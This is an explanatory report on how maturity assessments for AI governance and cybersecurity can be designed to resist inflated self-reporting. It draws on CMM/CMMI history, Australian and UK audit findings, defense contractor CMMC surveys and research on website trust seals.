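# Designing AI governance maturity assessments that resist inflated self-reporting

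## What a maturity assessment is and who relies on it

A maturity assessment measures how fully an organization carries out a set of practices and places the organization on an ordered scale of maturity levels. Companies and governments use such scales for software development, cybersecurity, personnel management and, more recently, AI governance.

The idea spread from software engineering. In 1979 Philip Crosby published a grid of five stages through which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM adapted it to software under Watts Humphrey, and in 1986 Humphrey took it to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government had asked for a way to judge the firms that wrote its software, and the SEI's work led to the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk,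 Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes the model's history and structure.

Four schemes that grade or certify organizations have run long enough to leave a useful record. Software process appraisals, now called CMMI and descended from the CMM, rate how well a company manages its development work. Payment card brands require businesses that handle card data to meet a security standard, and many of these businesses assess themselves by questionnaire. FedRAMP determines which cloud services US federal agencies may use, based largely on reports by assessors whom the cloud providers hire. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires defense contractors to protect sensitive information to a set level in order to win US military contracts.

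### One criterion at three levels

One criterion for an AI developer might be that it runs dangerous-capability tests before it releases a model. These tests check whether the model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network on its own. The undated introductory guide *AI Governance Maturity Models 101* reproduces a five-level scale from data ethics, with levels called Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Managed and Optimising. Three of these levels are enough to show how such a scale works.

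At the Initial level, testing depends on who is on the project. One team tries a few probes in the week before launch, another tries none, and nobody keeps the results. At the Defined level, the developer has a written company-wide policy that lists the tests, the model version they apply to, the result that holds up a release, and the person who decides. At the Managed level, every release goes through the tests, and the developer also measures how well the testing process works, perhaps by counting the dangerous capabilities that the tests missed and outside researchers found after release.

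At the Defined level, the third of five, practices "may not be fully implemented or adopted" across the organization, according to the guide. A developer with an excellent policy and patchy testing can therefore be rated level 3. The CMM's level 3 is also called Defined, but there Paulk and colleagues require all projects to use an approved version of the organization's standard process. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a "level 3" rating without the criteria behind it.

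The level numbers also do not support much arithmetic. Paulk and colleagues describe the levels as an ordinal scale, meaning that level 4 is above level 3 but the steps need not be equal. They expected moving from level 1 to level 2 to take several years in some organizations, and each later step to take about two years. An organization with one division at level 1 and another at level 5 is not clearly a level 3 organization. The current CMMI scale adds a level 0, which the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance* describes as work that "may or may not get completed".

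### Process, practice and outcome

The criteria for a maturity level can concern process, practice or outcomes. A process criterion is met if a procedure exists, such as a written testing policy. A practice criterion is met if people follow the procedure, for example if the developer tested the released version of each of its last four models. An outcome criterion is met if the procedure achieves its result, for example if the tests find dangerous capabilities where there are any and models that fail them stay off the market. An assessor can confirm that a policy exists by reading it, but needs records and interviews to check practice, and something closer to an experiment to check outcomes.

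In ordinary companies, written procedures and actual practice can differ. *Software Process Maturity and Organizational Politics* (Nielsen and Nørbjerg, 2001) describes a maker of advanced instruments. Nielsen and Nørbjerg worked with the company from 1997 to 1999 and interviewed seven of its ten project managers. Under the official procedure, a steering committee had to approve any change to a product's requirements. In practice, partly because the committee was slow, the project managers made the changes themselves and sometimes got approval afterwards. An assessor who read only the procedure would have recorded a control that often did not operate.

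On another project, the team wanted at least four months to investigate users and write the specification for a complex product. Management gave it five days. The team produced a specification in that time, but it was superficial and its own members never fully believed in it, so the practice was carried out without achieving its purpose. In a reverse case, one manager gave up planning the specification phase because the plans kept failing, yet still finished the project no more than a month late. These examples come from a handful of interviews at a single company, so they show that gaps between practice and purpose exist but not how common they are.

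Paulk and colleagues acknowledge that organizations at the lowest maturity level often develop products that work, though late and over budget, through the skill of particular people. A mature process is supposed to make success repeatable after those people leave. For the same reason, they distinguish process capability, the range of results one can expect from following a process, from process performance, the results it actually produces. A maturity level is evidence about process capability, and an individual project can fall short of it.

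Existing scales focus mainly on process and practice. The CMM groups the practices for each topic under headings that cover senior management's commitment, resources, the work itself, measurement, and compliance checks. Appraisers for its successor read documents and interview practitioners to verify that people follow the documented processes, according to IEEE's *Capability maturity model*. *AI Governance Maturity Models 101* acknowledges that many AI governance scales also focus on the implementation of policies and processes, and that it can be hard to tell whether these reduce risk. The guide suggests adding incident rates. That may work for biased or faulty outputs, which are common enough to count. It works less well for dangerous-capability tests, because the harms they are meant to prevent are rare or have yet to happen, so two years without an incident after a release are about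 as likely with a useless test program as with a good one.

### Maturity and conformance

A maturity rating also differs from a finding of conformance, which is a pass or a fail against a standard. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) maintain the vocabulary for checks of this kind. *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines its subject as a demonstration that specified requirements "are fulfilled". A developer that ran all but one of the required tests before release would therefore fail, and doing more than the standard requires would not improve the result. On a maturity scale, the same near miss would lower the rating by one level at most, and a low rating describes where the organization stands rather than marking it as having failed.

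In practice, maturity and conformance assessments overlap. Once someone specifies exactly what level 3 requires, an assessor can pass or fail an organization's claim to be at level 3. CMMC, despite its name, is mostly a conformance scheme. Its first level consists of 15 fixed security requirements and its second of 110, according to *About CMMC* from the Department of War (the current name of the US Department of Defense). The type and sensitivity of the information a contractor handles determine which set applies. A contractor at level 2 has met more requirements than one at level 1, but it does not necessarily manage its security more consistently, which is what a higher level in the CMM would mean.

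### Who vouches for a rating

In a self-assessment, an organization rates itself against published criteria. ISO/IEC class this as first-party work, even when an outside consultant does it under the organization's control. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the organization and has no interest in the matter as a user. Customers and regulators have such an interest, so ISO/IEC class their checks as second-party. In this report, an assessor is any person or firm outside the organization that examines evidence and issues a rating.

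An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that an assessment is accurate, so if the rating is wrong, it is clear who vouched for it. ISO/IEC use the word more broadly, for any formal statement that an organization or product has met its requirements. They call the statement a declaration when an organization makes it about itself, and certification when a third party makes it. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) lists the familiar examples of certification for quality management under ISO 9001 and for information security under ISO/IEC 27001. An attestation carries no legal guarantee of its own, and any consequences come from the contract or law that refers to it.

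Accreditation is formal approval of an assessor's competence, impartiality and consistency by a body that can withdraw that approval. ISO/IEC distinguish impartiality (objectivity about the result) from independence (freedom from another's control). An assessment firm that its client doesn't control may still favor the client because it wants to be hired again.

Assessors are also limited in what they can confirm. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that claims about past events or results are true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An assessor can verify that a developer tested its last model, but can only validate the claim that the same tests will catch the dangers of the next one, which provides weaker assurance.

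Several parties therefore stand between the people who write a criterion and the people who rely on the rating. The table lists them for two schemes, CMMI and CMMC. The CMMI column follows the CMMI Institute's description of its own program. For CMMC, a rule in the Federal Register (2025) covers the roles of the contracting officer and the company's "affirming official", and Purdue MEP's *Understanding the CMMC Phase-In Plan* names the body that authorizes assessors.

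| Role | Software process appraisals (CMMI) | Defense contractor cybersecurity (CMMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria writer | ISACA, the association that owns the model | For level 2, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, author of the 110 requirements |
| Organization | Opens its documents and staff to the appraisers | Assesses itself and enters the result in a government database; an affirming official attests to it |
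| Assessor | Appraisers from partner firms | Certified third-party assessment organizations |
| Overseer | ISACA, which authorizes the partners and audits their work | The Cyber AB, which authorizes the assessors |
| User of the rating | Buyers that require a level from their suppliers | Contracting officers, who set the level for each contract |

ISACA both writes the criteria and oversees the people who apply them, while CMMC gives those jobs to separate bodies. For now, though, CMMC can require only self-assessments, with a new affirmation every year. The government also conducts selected assessments itself, but these are second-party checks because it is the customer. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments mandatory from November. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it attributed the decision to compliance costs that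 it said were driving innovative companies out of defense work. The phase would have covered roughly 80,000 companies, according to Poireault's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026). By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes to the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

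### Private diagnosis and ratings with consequences

A safety manager at an AI company fills in a maturity questionnaire for the company's own use and reports that two of its last five models were released without testing. That answer may well win the manager a larger budget. If the questionnaire accompanies a bid for a government contract, the same answer may lose the company the bid. How much an honest answer hurts the company therefore depends on what the assessment is used for.

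The SEI recognized the difference early and built two methods on the one model. Both start with a questionnaire. A trained team then visits the site, interviews staff, reads documents and profiles strengths and weaknesses. In a software process assessment, Paulk and colleagues explain, the team works openly with managers and engineers to uncover problems and win support for fixing them. A software capability evaluation is closer to an audit. Its findings help a buyer choose a contractor or set an award fee, so the team looks for a documented trail that shows the process actually in use. The methods differ enough that training in one does not prepare a team for the other.

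These two uses have overlapped more in later practice. The CMMI Institute offers its appraisal both as a way to find and rank improvements and as a way to prove quality to customers. According to IEEE, the most rigorous appraisals produce an official rating that goes into a public database, and companies that want US defense contracts frequently use their ratings as evidence. A purely internal assessment can also become evidence for outsiders, with no change to its questions, once a sales team quotes the result, a regulator decides to inspect high scorers less often, or a buyer writes a minimum level into a tender.

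Paulk and colleagues still thought the two methods should give comparable results, since both use the same model. That is reasonable as far as the criteria go, but it also assumes that people describe their work to a buyer as they would to a colleague, and they have a reason not to when a contract is at stake.

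## Why organizations overstate their level, and by how much

Suppose that an AI developer is at level 2 and a government contract requires level 3. The developer can report level 2 and lose the contract, or it can report level 3 and hope that nobody checks. Call the gain from an undetected overstatement G, the loss if someone detects it L, and the chance of detection p, with an honest report as the zero point for both gain and loss. A developer that cares only about its average result will overstate when

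(1 − p)G > pL

An organization benefits on average from overstating its level when G(1 − p) > Lp, where G is the gain if the overstatement goes undetected, L is the loss if it is detected, and p is the chance of detection. This holds whenever p is below G/(G + L).

Suppose the contract is worth $10 million and detection costs the developer $10 million. The threshold is then 10/20, so overstating pays as long as the chance of detection is below 50%. If detection costs $30 million, the threshold falls to 10/40, or 25%. Now suppose the buyer checks one supplier in ten, and a check always finds the truth. Overstating is then worth $8 million on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) if the loss is $10 million, and still $6 million if the loss is $30 million. The loss would have to exceed $90 million before honesty paid better, or $990 million if the buyer checked only one supplier in a hundred. Losses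 that large are hard to impose, so stiffer penalties do little to deter overstating when checks are rare.

Some real schemes have checked nobody. In the Australian state of New South Wales, government agencies rate their own cybersecurity every year and send the results to a central office, which was due to begin auditing them in 2020–21. iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value* reports that the office had not audited any agencies when the state's auditor-general looked into it. The auditor-general might still catch an agency that overstates its level, but the office itself added nothing to p.

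The model leaves out reputation, repeated dealings, and the incentives of the manager who fills in the form. Reputation can increase both the gain from overstating and the loss from being caught, since a high rating may attract other customers and a scandal may drive them away. Repeated dealings usually favor honesty, because a buyer that catches a supplier once can inspect it every year afterwards or stop buying from it. But they can also keep an old overstatement in place, because a developer that reported level 3 last year will have to explain why it is at level 2 now. The manager may earn a bonus for reaching level 3 and change jobs before anyone checks, and would then gain from overstating even if it is a bad bet for the company. A manager who has to sign the attestation, however, may refuse a risk that the company would take.

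A bigger omission is that the model treats every overstatement as a choice.

### Honest error and deception

Inflation is the amount by which a reported level exceeds the level a competent independent check would give, whether the excess comes from error or intent. An investigator cannot distinguish error from intent by the size of the gap alone, and needs to know what the people who made the report believed at the time.

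Vague criteria are one source of honest error, as a well-documented case in Australia's federal government shows. Since 2013 the government has required its agencies to take basic cybersecurity measures, such as installing software updates promptly and restricting administrator accounts. Agencies rate themselves each year, and from 2018 until a new model took over in November 2024 they used four levels called Ad hoc, Developing, Managing and Embedded. A second scale, with three levels, covers the technical measures in more detail. In its 2017–18 audit, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) warned that shortcomings in the technical scale could lead agencies to overstate their compliance inadvertently. Three years later the ANAO was still asking the Attorney-General's Department, which ran the self-assessments, to explain how the levels on the two scales corresponded.

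People also give wrong answers because they don't know the right ones. When the ANAO examined how agencies protected their finance and personnel software, it found that most had assessed their computer networks as a whole rather than those applications specifically. One agency relied on another party to run some of its security controls and monitored them poorly. In the UK, the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes departments that lacked a good record of their own systems. A department that does not know which computers it has cannot know whether all of them are up to date. Several departments also had more than half of their cybersecurity jobs vacant in 2023–24, which left too few people to carry out core checks properly.

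Optimism is harder to identify as a cause. In 2022 the ANAO examined physical security at the Department of Social Services, which had given itself the top level, Embedded, on three policies. The department had sound measures in many places, but it had not always followed its own security plan, and its records of site approvals were incomplete. The ANAO advised other agencies to report what the evidence supports rather than "an aspirational state". By 2023 the chair of Parliament's audit committee was speaking of "a persistent optimism bias" in agencies' reports, as quoted by Medianet (2023). That phrase describes the pattern in the results better than it explains it, because the committee could not tell an agency that misread a criterion from one that hoped for the best.

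Bad news can also be softened as it moves up an organization. An engineer writes that the team tested three of the last five models, the team leader's summary says that testing is largely in place, and the director ticks the box. Each step changes the message only slightly, and the director may sign in good faith. Some evidence suggests that senior people miss a lot. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that 62% of Australian federal agencies passed at least four-fifths of their cybersecurity incidents on to senior executives in 2024–25. This suggests that executives in many of the other agencies heard about a smaller share, although some incidents will have been too minor to mention. In the UK, the National Audit Office found that departments' most senior boards often had no member with cyber expertise, so there may have been nobody at the top to question a reassuring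 summary.

Deliberate and sincere overstatement need different remedies. A penalty works on someone who knows that a report is false and is weighing G against L. A manager who sincerely believes the report expects a check to find nothing wrong, so a larger L gives them no reason to change it. At most, the penalty may make them look harder before signing.

An evidence rule states what an organization must have on file before it can claim a level. It is more useful against honest error than against deception. A developer that tested three of its five models could honestly say yes to "Tests its models before release", but not if the rule required a dated test log for every model released in the past year. The rule also makes lying riskier, because the developer would have to forge two logs and could no longer claim to have read the criterion differently.

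### Self-ratings that auditors have checked

To measure inflation, someone independent has to rate organizations against the same criteria they used to rate themselves. Government auditors and reviewers in Australia and the UK have done this for cybersecurity.

| Check | Who rated themselves | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| ANAO, 2017–18 | 3 agencies | 1 had rated itself inaccurately |
| ANAO, March 2021 | 3 agencies that claimed to have fully implemented at least one of four basic measures | 2 of the 3 had wrongly claimed a measure |
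| ANAO, June 2021 | 18 agencies, of which 5 claimed the Managing level | 4 of the 5 claims lacked support |
| ANAO, June 2022 | 19 agencies, of which 2 claimed Managing | Both claims had support |
| ANAO, May 2023 | 20 agencies, of which 2 claimed Managing | Both claims had support |
| National Audit Office, January 2025 | 35 UK government organizations, with 72 IT systems, 58 of them independently reviewed | Departments "largely overestimated" their resilience; no percentage given |

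The June 2021 review is the most informative of these. The ANAO read policies, interviewed staff and tested some of the security measures on finance and personnel systems. Five agencies claimed to be at the Managing level, which meant having all the mandatory measures fully in place. One had the evidence to support its claim. The other four either could not produce the required evidence or failed the ANAO's tests. An agency that couldn't produce evidence may still have had the measures in place, so these results don't prove that all four had poor security.

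The four agencies that overstated their level make up 80% of the five that claimed it, but only 22% of the 18 reviewed, because the other 13 admitted that they fell short. Which figure matters depends on who is using it. A minister who wants to know how honest agencies are in general might look at the 22%. A buyer who considers only suppliers that claim the required level should worry about the 80%, because it also covers only those that made the claim.

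Agencies sometimes underrated themselves too, reporting that they had not met requirements that the ANAO thought they had met. The agencies attributed the differences to how they had interpreted the scope and intent of the rules. That explanation is convenient after a failed audit, but the underrating makes it more believable, since an agency has no obvious reason to lie in that direction. In an earlier audit covered by FST Media, four agencies that had also rated themselves wrongly said they found it hard to tell whether they had met the intention of the measures.

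The March 2021 audit supports the same conclusion. One of the two agencies with a false claim was the Attorney-General's Department, which had reported that it fully kept its operating systems up to date when it had not. The department administered the scheme and wrote its guidance, so the false claim cannot be explained by nobody there knowing the rules.

In the next two years fewer agencies claimed the Managing level, and those that did could support the claim. Annual audits may have made agencies more careful, but two claims a year are too few to rule out chance. Problems also persisted with individual requirements. In 2023 six agencies reported that they met the requirement to restrict administrator accounts, but the ANAO found weaknesses in how two of them managed these accounts.

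The UK evidence covers more organizations in less detail. From 2018 to 2023, departments assessed themselves in an annual "security health check", with no independent review of their answers. On that basis the government estimated that 25% of its organizations met its minimum standards in 2022. In April 2023 it introduced GovAssure. Under this scheme, a department picks some of its critical IT systems, agrees a target for each with the Cabinet Office's security group, and assesses them with supporting evidence. An independent assessor then reviews the assessment and writes a final report. The National Audit Office reports that in GovAssure's first year, departments largely overestimated their resilience, and those with lower maturity did so most.

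That last pattern may arise partly because an organization near the bottom of a scale has little room to underrate itself. But it also fits the missing-knowledge explanation, because a department that keeps poor records of its systems will have trouble seeing what else is wrong with them.

Honest error probably accounts for much of the inflation that GovAssure found in the UK. Independent review was compulsory for systems that belonged to the main departments or supported critical national infrastructure. Those departments could expect an outsider to check their answers within months, so p was close to 1 and a deliberate overstatement had little chance of success. They still overestimated themselves, so review corrected the inflation after the fact but did not prevent it.

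None of these numbers applies directly to companies. The ANAO's 2021–2023 reviews covered large agencies it had selected for their weight in the government's accounts, and GovAssure covered systems that departments had selected themselves. No agency stood to win a contract with a better rating. A company that could win one has a larger G, so there would probably be more deliberate overstatement on top of the honest kind, but we can't tell from these audits how much more.

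Australia has been slow to act on its own findings. In 2021 the ANAO recommended that the Attorney-General's Department arrange some assurance that self-ratings were accurate, and the department agreed only "in principle". The parliamentary committee later asked for an external assurance process as well (Brandon How, *Govt urged to end reliance on 'inadequate' cyber self-assessments*). In the 2024–25 results, published in February 2026 (GovTech Review, *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed*, 2026), 92% of agencies still rated their own overall compliance as "Effective". The Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Assessment Report 2024–25* presents this as assurance to the public that agencies are meeting their security obligations. IDM reports that the government now plans a pilot to verify these self-assessments.

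IDM also reports that only 22% of agencies reached the required technical level on all eight of the government's core cybersecurity measures. The 70-point difference does not measure inflation, because that would require two ratings of the same thing. The 92% covers personnel, buildings and information handling as well as technology, and an agency can do well overall while missing one of eight demanding technical targets.

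### Higher scores and less confidence among defense contractors

US defense contractors have contracts at stake when they report their cybersecurity scores, and a contractor that knowingly reports a false score risks a fraud claim from the government. Contractors calculate these scores themselves, on a scale from −203 to +110. In May 2026, Merrill Research surveyed 302 contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to defense contractors. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the average score rose from −12 in 2024 to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% to 89% and then to 65%.

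Only 67% of the contractors had submitted a score, so the 65% refers to about 200 companies, and roughly 70 of them had doubts about the score they had given the government. CyberSheath has an interest in this result, since contractors who distrust their own scores are likely customers. Nobody checked the scores, so the survey shows how many companies had doubts but not how many scores were wrong or by how much.

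The drop in confidence most obviously suggests that contractors had been reporting higher scores than they could justify. David Schneer, the chief executive of Merrill Research, called the drop "the most striking finding this year" in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026), and took it as a reason to look beyond the reported score. A more innocent explanation is that a contractor with a very low score claims little and can easily be sure of it, whereas a score of +51 rests on many more claims, any of which might be wrong. Contractors may also understand the requirements better than before. The share who found them very difficult to understand fell from 52% to 40% in a year, and people who understand a standard better can see more ways to fall short of it.

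In May 2026 the government still planned to make outside assessments mandatory, though it later suspended the plan. The prospect of an assessor's visit may have led people to recheck answers they had not questioned before. If so, part of the fall in confidence was a healthy effect of a higher p. MeriTalk reports that 63% of the few contractors that had already been through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. More than a third did not, although nearly all of the group had paid for outside help to prepare.

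### Who seeks a lightly checked certificate

The organizations discussed so far had to report a rating or needed one to do business. When a certificate is voluntary, organizations also choose whether to seek it, and the weakest may be the most eager to do so. A developer with poor practices and no reputation gains much more from a certificate than one with excellent practices and a good name, whose customers hardly need it. If the issuer checks lightly, both can get one for the same fee and effort, so developers with poor practices end up with a disproportionate share of the certificates, which economists call adverse selection.

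Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested the idea on the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, relied mainly on sites' self-assessments. Edelman compared certification with separate data from SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most visited sites. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs on offer to check for spyware.

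By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without one (2.5%). A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. Edelman derives from Bayes' rule that a certificate should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Here, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

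Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with forms and downloads that could fail a test, because sites with seals might be more complicated and have more of them. The seal still went with lower trustworthiness. TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, against 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (This is lower than 5.4% because it includes members outside the most visited sites.) However, Edelman had no record of sites' earlier behavior and had to assume that they had always behaved as they did at the time of the study. If visitors are slow to notice a decline, later members without good practices benefit from the reputation of early members that had them.

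When an earlier version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The study's measure is also open to objection, because TRUSTe's rules dealt mostly with privacy, and a site could follow them while bundling adware with its downloads. The study shows that the seal misled visitors about whether a site was safe, but it is weaker evidence that sites broke the rules they had agreed to. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses. However, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it did not require a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward.

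A competing seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record, and it evaluated them in detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy. With so few cases, the difference from sites without the seal is not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggests that BBBOnLine sites were less trustworthy than sites without the seal, by a wider margin than for TRUSTe, though it narrowly misses significance. Edelman concludes that the stricter seal avoided TRUSTe's problem. The full sample supports that, but the result for sites with forms or downloads does not, and there is little evidence that the seal identified better sites. The stricter checks also caused delays and a backlog of applicants. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates in total, and it later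 closed the program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to join.

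## Who chooses what is examined in software process appraisals

An outside appraiser stops an organization from grading itself, but the organization may still decide what the appraiser sees. Suppose a software company runs 40 projects and puts forward a single division with six of them. The appraiser examines the best three, the division earns level 5, and the company advertises itself as a level 5 company. The appraiser has made no mistake, but a buyer whose work goes to another division has learned almost nothing about how that division works.

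Companies exaggerated their CMM and CMMI ratings once buyers began to ask for them, and the models' owners have been changing the rules in response for about twenty years.

### How defense buyers came to ask for a level

The SEI's first tool for judging defense bidders was a 1987 questionnaire. In *Bursting the CMM Hype* (2004), an investigation for the magazine *CIO*, Koch quotes a former manager at the defense contractor Westinghouse who said it was "easy to cram for the test". In 1991 the SEI replaced the questionnaire with the CMM and began authorizing lead appraisers to head the visits to companies.

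The Department of Defense's *Reuse of Software Capability Evaluations in Source Selection* (1998) describes how the government sent its own teams to evaluate bidders for contracts. The purchasing office told each bidder which projects the team would examine. A later team could reuse an earlier team's observations but generally not its ratings, because the company's process might have changed and two teams can rate the same observations differently. The department wanted to stop paying for repeated evaluations of the same companies, and most of the people who developed the procedure favored an eventual move to independent evaluators, whose results many buyers could share.

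In an October 1999 memo, reprinted alongside Alder's *Plot Your Course* (2000), Under Secretary of Defense J. S. Gansler ordered an evaluation of every contractor that developed software for the department's largest programs. The goal was Level 3, and a contractor that fell short had to submit a plan and schedule for fixing its deficiencies. The evaluation had to cover the business unit that would do the work, and he encouraged buyers to reuse earlier results only if they were less than two years old.

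The ratings that companies advertised a few years later often met neither condition. Koch reports that by 2004 companies were hiring lead appraisers themselves and quoting the result to every customer. Many government agencies asked for level 3, and corporate technology chiefs used level 5 to shorten their lists of unfamiliar offshore suppliers. According to *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007), the Defense Department had no policy that required any CMMI level, but many of its programs wrote one into their requests for proposals.

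### How an appraisal runs

An appraisal begins with choosing the organizational unit to be rated, which can be a whole company, a division or one site. The sponsor, usually the executive who wants the rating, agrees on the unit with the lead appraiser, and they then choose which projects will represent it. Carnegie Mellon University's *How Many Ways Can SCAMPI Be Cooked?* (2008) acknowledges that the sponsor's objectives largely influence these decisions, and that the size of the unit and the number of projects greatly affect cost. A small unit is therefore cheaper to appraise, and it is also easier to prepare.

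The appraisal team then reads documents from the chosen projects, interviews staff in confidence and rates the unit. In 2004 a typical team was three to seven of the company's own employees under a lead appraiser. According to Koch, the appraisal took one to three weeks, covered 10% to 30% of the company's projects and cost about $100,000.

A thorough appraisal of a large unit takes a lot of work. Raytheon described one from 2006 that covered a business with more than 300 programs and 8,000 employees. A team of nine spent five weeks on site and interviewed 138 people. Even so, the appraisal left out a separate computer services unit with 1,800 employees. Such an exclusion is fine as long as nobody uses the rating to sell the excluded unit's work.

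### How a true rating became a false claim

All the software services companies that Koch interviewed said their maturity level applied across the company, although appraisers had examined at most 30% of their projects. An SEI official denied that companies made such claims, but a quick news search turned up four companies that advertised level 5 for the whole enterprise without saying what the appraisers had examined.

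The companies argued that since level 3 requires all projects to use the organization's standard process, the other projects presumably follow it well if the sampled ones do. That would be reasonable if the sample were random. If 30 of a company's 200 projects ignored the standard process, a random sample of 20 would miss all 30 only about 3% of the time, but a company that picks the 20 itself can leave them all out every time.

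Companies influenced what was examined. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell and Saiedian, 2000) lists inappropriate sample projects among the practices that distorted results when the government evaluated its contractors. The rules for company-sponsored appraisals did little to prevent this. In a 2005 conference presentation, the Business Transformation Institute complained that the official method gave hardly any advice on building a representative sample. In *CMMI V2.0 Random Sample Generation* (2021), a lead appraiser recalls a "unit" of 50,000 people rated on the basis of one four-person project. That appraisal also skipped planning, requirements and measurement, which are among the most basic topics in the model.

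A company could also prepare the evidence. O'Connell and Saiedian mention deliberately vague documents and coached staff. One lead appraiser told Koch about a company where management had told all the developers what to say. The appraiser stopped the interviews and began calling people in without notice. The company turned out to be very good and would have earned its level without the coaching. Rehearsed answers therefore don't prove that a company has something to hide, but they do make interviews much less useful.

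Ratings also never expired. Some Indian services companies were hiring 50 to 60 developers a week in 2004, or at least 7,800 in three years. A company growing this fast could keep advertising a level it had received before most of its staff arrived. Most of the experts Koch consulted thought a rating more than two years old was probably out of date.

Appraisers also came under pressure. One recalled an executive who asked, "How much for a Level 2?" The appraiser walked out, but a colleague stayed, and the company got its rating. Employees on the appraisal team had to report on their co-workers while their employer hoped for a particular level. A company could also use a lead appraiser from its own staff.

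Some companies lied, and buyers had no way to find out, because the SEI would not say which companies it had appraisal records for. An offshore supplier that had never been appraised told a Chicago company that it was at level 4. Koch's evidence consists of interviews, some anonymous, so it shows how companies exaggerated their ratings but not how often.

### Suppliers that did not work at their level

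The Defense Department looked into the matter between 2005 and 2007. *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts* (Osiecki, 2006) describes the industry summit that began this work in September 2005. A government team then reviewed the issues, and the agency that manages defense contracts collected data on suppliers. Schaeffer and colleagues report that these data confirmed inconsistencies between the ratings suppliers claimed and the performance the government observed. They do not say how many suppliers fell short of their claimed ratings, or by how much.

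*Use of CMMI in Acquisition Environments* (Gallagher and Adams, 2006) describes a program in which more than ten contractor teams were building a system with several million lines of code. Every contractor site was at CMMI level 3 or higher. Eighteen months after the contract award, the program office appraised the joint team and found missing or outdated project plans, undefined engineering processes, and requirements that the team could not trace to the design or the tests. Project planning and requirements management belong to level 2.

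All the ratings may still have been correct, since a single project can fall short of its organization's level, and ten companies with ten good processes can fail to agree on a common one. Gallagher and Adams presumably chose the program because it was striking. But suppliers had a reason to treat the level as an end in itself. Baldwin (2007), in *CMMI—Next Steps*, blames "level-mania" for defeating the purpose of the model, which was to get suppliers to use good processes from the start of each project.

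### The repairs

The sponsors of CMMI changed the rules in version 1.2, which fully replaced the previous version at the end of August 2007. More changes followed in later versions.

| Problem | Repair | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| A small unit's level advertised for the whole company | Fuller disclosure of the unit and its projects, from 2006 | No known measurement |
| Hand-picked projects | A formula for the minimum sample, from 2011 | Number of projects examined did not change |
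| Hand-picked projects | Random selection, from 2019 | No known measurement |
| Old ratings | Expiry after three years, from version 1.2 | No known measurement |
| Claims that buyers could not check | Public posting of results, from version 1.2 | No known measurement |
| Lenient or partial appraisers | Independent lead appraisers, stricter certification and central review, from version 1.2 | Share of level 4 and 5 ratings fell, for reasons nobody has tested |

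Lead appraisers already had to file a disclosure statement, but Schaeffer and colleagues say it was often unclear which part of a large corporation had earned the maturity level. The new form had to list the projects excluded as well as those included, and the percentage of the organization they represented. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMMI v1.2 Upgrade Training* (2006) adds that the lead appraiser had to sign to confirm that the scope was representative. The sponsor had to sign to confirm that the statement was accurate and allow the SEI to audit it.

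A company could still leave out its worst projects by defining the business unit narrowly. According to CMMI Institute's *Excluded Projects*, appraisers need not list projects outside the unit, because the rating does not apply to them. That is logical, but a buyer must then work out how much of the company the rating leaves out. CMMI Institute's *Ensuring Accuracy in Organizational Scoping* also notes that a growing number of appraisers' submissions needed corrections to the fields that define the unit.

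**Sampling rules.** Version 1.2 told appraisers to choose representative projects, and the 2011 method added a formula. The company first identifies the differences that affect how its projects work, such as location or type of customer, and sorts the projects into subgroups accordingly. If a unit has B projects in S subgroups, a subgroup with b projects must supply at least

b × S / B

projects, and never less than one. Suppose that a unit's 300 projects divide evenly into new development and maintenance. Each subgroup must supply 150 × 2 / 300 = 1 project. A unit with 30 projects, divided in the same way, must also supply one from each. The minimum therefore depends on how many kinds of work the company says it does, and hardly at all on how many projects it has. A company that reports no relevant differences has one subgroup and needs one project.

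In *SCAMPI A V1.3 MDD Usage Profile*, Campo (2012), a Raytheon engineer who had helped to write the latest version of CMMI, compared 428 appraisals under the old method with 850 under the new one. Appraisers examined an average of 4.4 projects under the old method and 4.2 under the new one, with a median of four in both cases. The median unit had 58 people under the old method and 63 under the new. Neither difference was statistically significant. Under the new method, 16% of appraisals reported no relevant differences between projects, and in 11 cases the sample broke the rules by leaving out a whole subgroup.

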